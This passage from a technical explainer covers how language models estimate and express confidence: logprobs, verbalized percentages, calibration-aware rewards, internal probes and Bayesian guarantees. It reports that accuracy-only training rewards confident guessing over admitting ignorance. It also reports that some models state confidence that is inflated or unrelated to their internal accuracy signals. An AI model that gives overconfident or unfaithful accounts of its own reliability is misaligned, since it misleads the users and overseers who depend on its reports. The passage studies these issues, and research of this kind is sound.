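Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models that help separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of post-training in general. The first was the base model Mistral 7B. The second was that model after further training on example conversations with ordinary log loss. The third was the second model after direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers that people or other models prefer over the alternatives. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two were better calibrated. Training on example conversations with log loss therefore harmed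 calibration less than training on preferences did.

Tao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested Qwen3 models of various sizes on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Post-trained versions had lower calibration error than base versions, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Both results held for the token-based score and the other two measures in the study.

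Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers had the same meaning, whereas Tao and colleagues measured the length-normalized probability of a single response. Tao and colleagues' prompt also asked for brief reasoning and expressions of confidence, and base models follow such instructions less well than post-trained models do. Their score averages over every token in the response, including tokens unrelated to the answer, and the Apple theory makes no prediction about that average. The Qwen3 result is therefore good evidence that post-training can improve a commonly used confidence score, but weak evidence that post-training preserves the calibration pretraining produced.

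Miscalibrated probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers. In a 2025 paper on multiple-choice questions, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh found that chat models' probabilities were poorly calibrated but still helped predict which answers were right. If the main effect of post-training is uniform overconfidence, temperature scaling can correct much of the error, though it requires access to the probabilities and some questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained with RLHF.

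### What a logprob measures after reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The logprob of the final answer then depends on that reasoning. If r stands for the reasoning text, the overall probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r), summed over all possible reasoning texts.

A single run gives only p(y | x, r) for the reasoning the model wrote in that run. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts conclude that the answer to a problem is 42, and 40% conclude that it is 36. The model's final answer matches its conclusion 99% of the time and is the other number 1% of the time. The overall probability of 42 is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%. But a user who reads the final answer's logprob sees a probability of 99% after almost every run, whether the answer is 42 or 36.

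When a model reasons before answering, the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning it takes, and it has already taken one by the time it writes the answer. The answer's logprob therefore mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the text before it. The logprob is still somewhat informative, because it may fall when the reasoning ends without a clear conclusion.

Sampling several complete runs recovers the 60%, but this number may be miscalibrated too. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, even when it made up a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 runs give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 60%, which is much too low if the most common answer to such questions is almost always right.

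Tao and colleagues report that switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models improved all three of their measures. Across all the models they tested, those that reasoned were on average much better calibrated and slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Higher accuracy could explain part of such an improvement. If a model's confidence is 99% for every answer, raising its accuracy from 70% to 85% cuts its calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, although its confidence is as uninformative as before. But higher accuracy doesn't explain the better separation of right and wrong answers, and Tao and colleagues found that some reasoning models had better uncertainty estimates without being more accurate. Their token-based score covered the whole response, so it could reflect uncertainty in earlier tokens that the final answer's logprob would not.

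### Losing access to logprobs

In a late 2023 guide, OpenAI encouraged developers to use token log probabilities (logprobs) to set confidence thresholds and send doubtful cases to a person. Its API could return the logprob of each token in an answer, along with up to five likely alternatives to each. OpenAI has since archived the guide, and its reasoning models mostly don't provide logprobs.

A user on OpenAI's developer forum had relied on logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove them when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. According to a reply in the thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that some GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Other models in that series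 returned logprobs when users switched reasoning off, though requests for several alternatives per token sometimes caused server errors.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra, which the company described at launch in September as its most capable model, doesn't support logprobs.

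Google appears to have made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that neither model returned logprobs through either of Google's interfaces, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply calls this intended behaviour and says that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gives no reason.

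Losing access to token probabilities matters less for a reasoning model's final answer, because the probability would often have been close to 100% anyway. It matters more for P(True), which depends on the exact probability of one token. Users also can't apply temperature scaling to scores they can't see. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still read every token probability.

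Some companies now sell probabilities as a separate product. In October 2026, OpenAI released an interface that uses GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In *Release*, Willison (2026) gives it a photograph of two pelicans and asks whether the image contains any mammals. It returns a single probability, 0.0.

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, list similar products from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare. They tested six such models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, asking each model for the probability that a log contained an error. They advise against automatically using 0.5 as the threshold for flagging a log. A model that gives 0.40 to every log with an error and 0.10 to every other log separates the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every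 error.

Like the older classifiers, these products work from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, but the probabilities aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, published on a software company's blog, Islam (2026) asked TypeSafe's Jev model to sort customer messages into 77 categories. Answers with a reported confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting one temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

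When a reasoning model doesn't provide logprobs, users can still sample free-text answers repeatedly and group them by meaning. At GPT-6.1 Sol's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, generating 50 responses of 10,000 tokens costs $5 in total, compared with 10 cents for one. Asking the model to state its confidence as part of a single answer is much cheaper.

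## Confidence that the model states in its answer

A chatbot can end an answer with "90% confident" or soften it with "probably". Any model that writes text can provide this verbalized confidence, even if its developer withholds the token probabilities. The stated confidence also applies to the claim itself rather than to one wording of it. But the model generates a percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing in its design makes that percentage match how often its answers are right.

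### Training GPT-3 to state percentages

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to get calibrated percentages of this kind from a language model. They worked with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and a collection of arithmetic problems:

1. They divided addition and subtraction problems into narrow types, for example by the number of digits.
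2. GPT-3 answered 100 problems of each type, and they calculated the share it got right.
3. They labelled every answer with the share for its type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of a type, all its answers of that type got the label 30%, including the right ones.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 labelled answers, so that it learned to write the label after the answer.

The researchers then tested the model on two unfamiliar kinds of problem. One kind had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and was much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems. The other kind involved multiplication and division. The Brier scores, for which lower is better, were:

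| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On the first set, the stated percentage was clearly the best measure, although it was still too low on average. On the second, it did no better than giving the same number every time. What GPT-3 had learned therefore carried over to new problems, but not reliably. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than their fixed labels, but chose the labels because they were easier to use with OpenAI's interface.

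### Asking for a number or a phrase

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models could state useful percentages without any such training. They tested five models that had gone through RLHF on trivia, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. Because several of the models didn't provide token probabilities, the researchers estimated each model's probability for an answer from ten samples. They compared this estimate with a percentage that the model wrote next to its answer. The expected calibration errors for the two OpenAI models were:

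| Model and measure | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

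When the model made four guesses, it gave a probability for each, and the researchers used the highest. This often cut the calibration error by half or more, much as people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve calibration as much. GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error on trivia was 0.131 when it gave its confidence in a separate reply after the answer, 0.110 when it also reasoned step by step, and 0.068 when it gave the answer and confidence together.

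Better-calibrated confidence was not always more informative. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident. On trivia, Claude 1 and Llama 2 did worse on this measure with stated percentages than with confidence estimated from samples, even though the percentages were better calibrated.

The researchers also let models choose from a list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people about what each phrase meant to them. The second used how often the model was right when it chose the phrase, so if answers marked "likely" were right 55% of the time, "likely" counted as 55%. On the science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured values. Like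 temperature scaling, the second method needs questions with known answers.

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on exam questions and used a second language model to rate how uncertain each response sounded, based on words such as "probably" and "might". These ratings were better calibrated than both the token-based score and a percentage the model gave on request, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. Part of this advantage came from small models, which often failed to follow the instructions. The second model rated such responses as uncertain, and most of them were wrong, so the rating detected badly formed responses rather than doubt the model had expressed.

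Stated percentages also depend on how the user asks. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used several equivalent prompts to ask models for their confidence in the same answers. The scores changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, changing the prompt would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

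### Why accuracy rewards encourage guessing

Much of the training that produces today's models rewards only right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or blank one. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Whatever the model believes, guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, as long as some answer has a chance of being right. This is true even of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

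Developers also compare finished models on exams of this kind. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

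A reward for accuracy alone also ignores the percentage that the model writes beside its answer. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model writes "60% confident" or "100% confident", so the reward never corrects a percentage that is too high. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which even well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning.

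### Rewarding calibration

Damani and colleagues therefore included the number in the reward. Their model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. Because a² = a, the formula simplifies to R = 2aq − q². An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

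2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. If p is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The highest average reward is p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to the exam with thresholds. Multiplying that exam's points by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t earns q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. These are exactly half of Damani's rewards. Training with the Brier term in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, and the user can choose one later.

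Not every proper scoring rule works here. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with a stated confidence of 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model could score higher by giving answers it is sure are wrong. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty is never larger than the reward for a right answer.

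Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

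| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the accuracy reward was wrong on 37% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated that error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On six unfamiliar datasets, it only halved the calibration error, to 0.21.

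A weakness of this approach is that reinforcement learning can reward or punish only the percentages that a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined three newer open models and found that, before this training, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. The paper proves that the update for each percentage shrinks in proportion to how often the model writes it, so training has little effect on a percentage that appears in one answer out of a hundred. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had moved its usual percentages closer to its average accuracy without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

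Wang and colleagues solve this by first fine-tuning the model on examples with many confidence percentages. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. Starting from this model improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reward methods they tried.

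*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much training examples of low confidence matter. Cacioli fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B to state confidence percentages based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right. The original plan left out questions that the model usually got wrong, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Including those questions raised it to 0.77. Cacioli labels this result exploratory because the change came after the planned test had failed. The model then wrote almost only "5%" or "95%", and its answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. It had learned to separate answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely, but not to state accurate probabilities.

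### How well recent models do

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test of 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than calibrated guessing, which scores 0.1875. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

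A person with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, nearly the same as the best models. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, and the person answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the person had stated 70.5% confidence in every answer, the score would have been 0.208, so judging answers individually halved it. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its stated confidence reduced that by only 28%. By this measure, the person was considerably better at telling which answers were right.

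Tests of models released since then have also found large errors in stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In one set of 123 such answers, the average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of percentages.

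In the most demanding test, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. The model chose 100 that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. The researchers excluded unclear problems and those already solved, leaving 87. The stated probabilities for these averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine, all with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem.

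The probabilities were still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the first group, though nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The overconfidence also looks worse because Khaitan and colleagues have no results for problems to which the model gave less than 50%. A list of problems that a model expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

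On tasks that depend on subjective judgement, a model's stated confidence may contain almost no information about whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing authors' ages. A user could have used the stated percentages to identify the model more easily than to spot its wrong answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88% regardless of the question.

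Overconfidence seems to depend more on the type of task than on the choice of model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the model for 15%. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model included for comparison, had an average confidence 16 percentage points above its accuracy.

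### What does the number reflect?

A percentage can look well calibrated without depending on the answer at all. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible, and set the confidence in each answer to the average success rate on that question. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore received the same confidence, yet the score had a calibration error of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The paper also tested ten real confidence measures, including stated percentages, on 11 language models. Most of the measures changed little when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning, as they should, but they also changed too little when the meaning was different.

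Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when its training target is its own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong:

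consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

Before training, the models' written percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The researchers then added LoRA adapters and a small output layer that produced the confidence directly as a number, before the model answered. Its correlation with accuracy on new topics was 0.73. But on medical topics absent from the training data, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence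 correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Across the ten models, too, confidence followed consistency more closely the more a question differed from the training questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned in training to judge how concentrated their own answers were, which works on any subject, and also learned their success rates on familiar kinds of question, which doesn't transfer. Only the success rates can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Like answer concentration, semantic entropy misses such mistakes.

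Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded this activity as a long list of numbers for each question, then fitted two linear probes, which are weighted sums of those numbers. One probe predicted how often the model would answer correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. But the two sets of weights were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

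This result suggests that the network contains information about its accuracy that isn't reflected in the stated percentage. The cosine alone is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two probes can point in different directions and still give correlated outputs. Miao and Ungar provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They estimated accuracy from the internal signal, then shifted the network's activity until the model wrote a matching percentage. This reduced calibration errors by a factor of four to seven.

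The two studies are compatible because Miao and Ungar fitted and tested their accuracy probes on questions from the same datasets. If Yax and colleagues are right, on unfamiliar subjects such a probe would mostly detect consistency, so a model that faithfully reported the probe's estimate would still be confident in mistakes it makes consistently.

### Do better training and more reasoning close the gap?

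One objection to these findings is that the models tested were small and had little relevant training, and that newer models do better. Training with Damani's calibration reward can help, even on unfamiliar datasets. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, though it was 0.121 at the highest. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Tao and colleagues found that models that reasoned gave over 20% fewer highly overconfident answers.

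*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models at judging whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence, but a model's verdict can be consistent with its stated confidence and still be wrong.

More reasoning doesn't always help. Miao and Ungar asked models to solve a problem and rate their confidence in the same response. The models' internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the models only gave a rating. When they also solved the problem, the two directions became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. These models weren't specifically trained to reason, so the result may not apply to current ones. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem in more recent models.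 Solving the problem usually improved calibration, but it made almost no difference on trivia, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration got much worse on logic problems.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, also shows no steady improvement in calibration as reasoning effort increases. GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was 11.7% at high effort, 4.3% at the next level and 10.8% at the maximum, although it solved more problems at each step. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of about 2%, but an automated checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model that assigned 2% confidence to every proof would have a similarly low error without identifying any of the successful ones.

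Reasoning can expose a mistake when the model has a way to check its answer, as in arithmetic. It is less likely to help when the model has learned a false fact, because the reasoning will often rely on that fact. Training on graded answers can correct that, but Yax and colleagues' results suggest that the correction extends little beyond the subjects of those answers.

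## Which reliability guarantees were lost

When developers abandoned ensemble and Bayesian methods, they lost some useful measurements but fewer guarantees than the methods' reputation suggests. A guarantee is a theorem that a property holds whenever certain conditions are met. Among the older methods, only exact Bayesian inference came with strong guarantees about uncertainty, and nobody could run it on a large network. Deep ensembles did well in tests on corrupted images, but no theorem implies that result, so it may fail in the next test.

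### What exact Bayesian inference guarantees

The coverage of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Bayesian 95% intervals have a coverage of exactly 95% under three conditions:

1. The prior is correct, so it matches how often each possible truth occurs.
2. The model family contains the process that produced the data.
3. The calculation of the posterior is accurate.

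The interval for a dataset D contains 95% of the posterior probability by construction. Under the three conditions, the posterior is the actual probability of each possible truth given D. The truth therefore lies in the interval with 95% probability for every D, and so also on average. By the same reasoning, the Bayesian model average is calibrated, even on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same.

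A wrong prior can make intervals much less reliable when data are scarce. Suppose a researcher measures a quantity once, with a standard error of 1, and uses a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 as the prior. For a measurement m, the 95% interval is m/2 ± 1.39. If such quantities do vary with a standard deviation of 1, the interval contains the true value 95% of the time. If they vary with a standard deviation of 3, this coverage falls to 62%. Averaging a hundred measurements raises the coverage to 94%, because the data then outweigh the prior.

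Neural networks satisfy none of the three conditions in practice. Researchers usually give every weight the same bell curve as a prior for convenience. They have no reason to think any weight setting exactly reproduces the process that produces photographs or web text. Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, after 61 million passes through a small dataset, only approximated the posterior.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a weaker guarantee that the posterior concentrates on the truth as the amount of data grows without limit. This guarantee requires that the model family contain the truth and that Bayesian inference be feasible. They point out that testing whether the family contains the truth is often very hard or impossible. If it doesn't, the meaning of the Bayesian split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty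 is unclear.

The table compares exact inference with the methods that people have used in practice.

| Property | Exact Bayesian inference, if its conditions hold | Ensembles and dropout | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on familiar data | Guaranteed on average | Often good in tests | Good after pretraining, often worse after post-training | Often too high |
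| Doubt that grows on unfamiliar inputs | Doubt is the right size, but need not grow | Often grows, but too little | No guarantee | No guarantee, mixed test results |
| Telling ignorance from chance | Yes, from disagreement within the posterior | Partly, but misses shared errors | Not from a single prediction | Not from a single percentage |
| Intervals with the stated coverage | Guaranteed on average | 36% to 92% for 95% intervals in one test | 90% for 99% sets in one test | 65% for 99% intervals in one test |
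| Doubt that shrinks with evidence | Guaranteed on average | Usual for ensembles, not for dropout at a preset rate | Possible through the prompt, no guarantee | Possible through the prompt, no guarantee |

### Familiar data

The move to single models reduced reliability only slightly on data similar to the training data, because pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Post-training often worsens this calibration, but an ensemble whose members all went through the same post-training would probably be overconfident too.

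Many of the newer scores are not probabilities, a loss that is easy to overlook. Ou and colleagues' list of evaluations shows that researchers test most Bayesian methods for calibration, but test most scores based on token probabilities or repeated sampling only for ranking, meaning whether right answers score better than wrong ones. A semantic entropy of 1.2 bits may rank an answer correctly, but a user can't tell from it how often such answers are wrong until someone has measured the error rate at that level.

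### Unfamiliar inputs

A model's uncertainty can increase on unfamiliar inputs and still be much too low. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) examined predictions for images of handwritten digits. For each image, they took the smallest set of digits whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. On upright images, a deep ensemble's sets averaged 1.04 digits and contained the right one 99.8% of the time. On rotated images, the sets averaged 2.09 digits but contained the right one only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for a single network. Variational inference had the highest rate, 71%, but its sets averaged nearly five digits.

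More accurate Bayesian inference can make predictions worse. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had done badly on corrupted images, and *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explained why. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for one conventionally trained network. On clean photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate than the network by over five percentage points.

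Handwritten digits provide the simplest example of the mechanism:

1. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is always 0.
2. The network multiplies the weights attached to these pixels by 0. The weights have no effect on how well it fits the data, so their posterior is the same as their prior.
3. Each network in the Bayesian average therefore has random weights there. Conventional training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights to 0.
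4. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, the conventional network ignores it. The Bayesian networks multiply it by their random weights and pass the result to the next layer.

If 100 such pixels each have a value of 0.5 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5 to the input of every first-layer unit. Averaging many networks doesn't cancel this, because the units respond nonlinearly. The same problem arises for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images, not just for black pixels.

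The prior caused this failure by making large weights plausible where the data provided no evidence against them. The model family was not the cause, since it included the conventional network, which performed much better. More training images of the same kind would not have helped, unlike the extra measurements in the earlier example. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior with little variance in the directions in which the training images don't vary, which made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, though not all. Ensembles avoid most of the problem because each member is a conventionally trained network.

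For language models, the evidence is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that these predictions were still accurate on unfamiliar questions, and that larger models made better ones. By contrast, Yax and colleagues' more recent models were often confident about mistakes they made consistently on unfamiliar subjects.

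### Can one prediction express ignorance?

Users of a single model mainly lose the ability to tell why it is uncertain. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) mentions a common criticism of using equal probabilities to represent ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of 50%. A measure based on these probabilities alone, such as entropy, can't distinguish ignorance from chance, and neither can a stated confidence of 50%.

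One remedy is to train a network to output a distribution over probabilities. The distribution would be a spike at 50% for a coin known to be fair, and spread evenly from 0% to 100% for a coin whose bias is unknown.

Bengs and colleagues prove that ordinary training does not make such a network honest. Suppose 70% of the observed tosses are heads. The network outputs a distribution Q over the probability of heads, θ, and its loss is the average Brier score of values of θ drawn from Q. That loss works out as

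0.21 + (mean of θ − 0.7)² + variance of θ.

The training loss is lowest when the variance is zero, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or ten million. Training therefore rewards the network for expressing complete certainty about the coin, however little evidence it has.

Some methods penalize the learned distribution for moving away from an even spread. This preserves some doubt, but the amount depends on the penalty the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the learned distribution on a scale from 0 to about 10 bits. The entropy was 0 with a penalty strength of 0.00001, 1.6 with 0.1 and 4.9 with 10. The difficulty arises because the data contain only heads and tails, with no examples of how much doubt about the coin would have been justified.

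Collecting more labels for each input can solve part of this problem. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast, and can't tell the X-rays apart. Two doctors who judge them independently will disagree on about 500 if every X-ray is ambiguous, and on none if every X-ray has a clear answer. With only one opinion per X-ray, both cases give about 500 votes for a cast and 500 against.

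The same calculation works for intermediate cases. If the true probability for an X-ray is p, two doctors disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single opinion. Disagreement about 300 of the 1,000 X-rays therefore implies an average aleatoric variance of 0.15. The total variance of a 50/50 prediction is 0.25, so the remaining 0.10 is epistemic. In their paper on higher-order calibration, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model trained on such repeated labels can estimate the aleatoric part correctly, on average over all inputs with the same prediction. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data were produced, but it requires repeated labels, which are unavailable for outcomes that occur only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

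### Evidence from inside the network

The argument about single predictions applies only to a model's output. The model also computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, and these may contain information that the output probabilities don't. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tested this with Meta's LLaMA models by trying to separate texts such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one right continuation, from texts such as "Vänern is", which has many.

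The researchers ran the 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after its training and selected tokens for which its prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They then gave the same text to the 65-billion-parameter model. If the larger model was almost certain, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic. If its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the smaller model's internal activity alone.

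The probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's entropy. It still reached 0.79 on code without further training. These tests left out intermediate cases, and including them lowered the probe's accuracy on Wikipedia text from about 85% to 75%.

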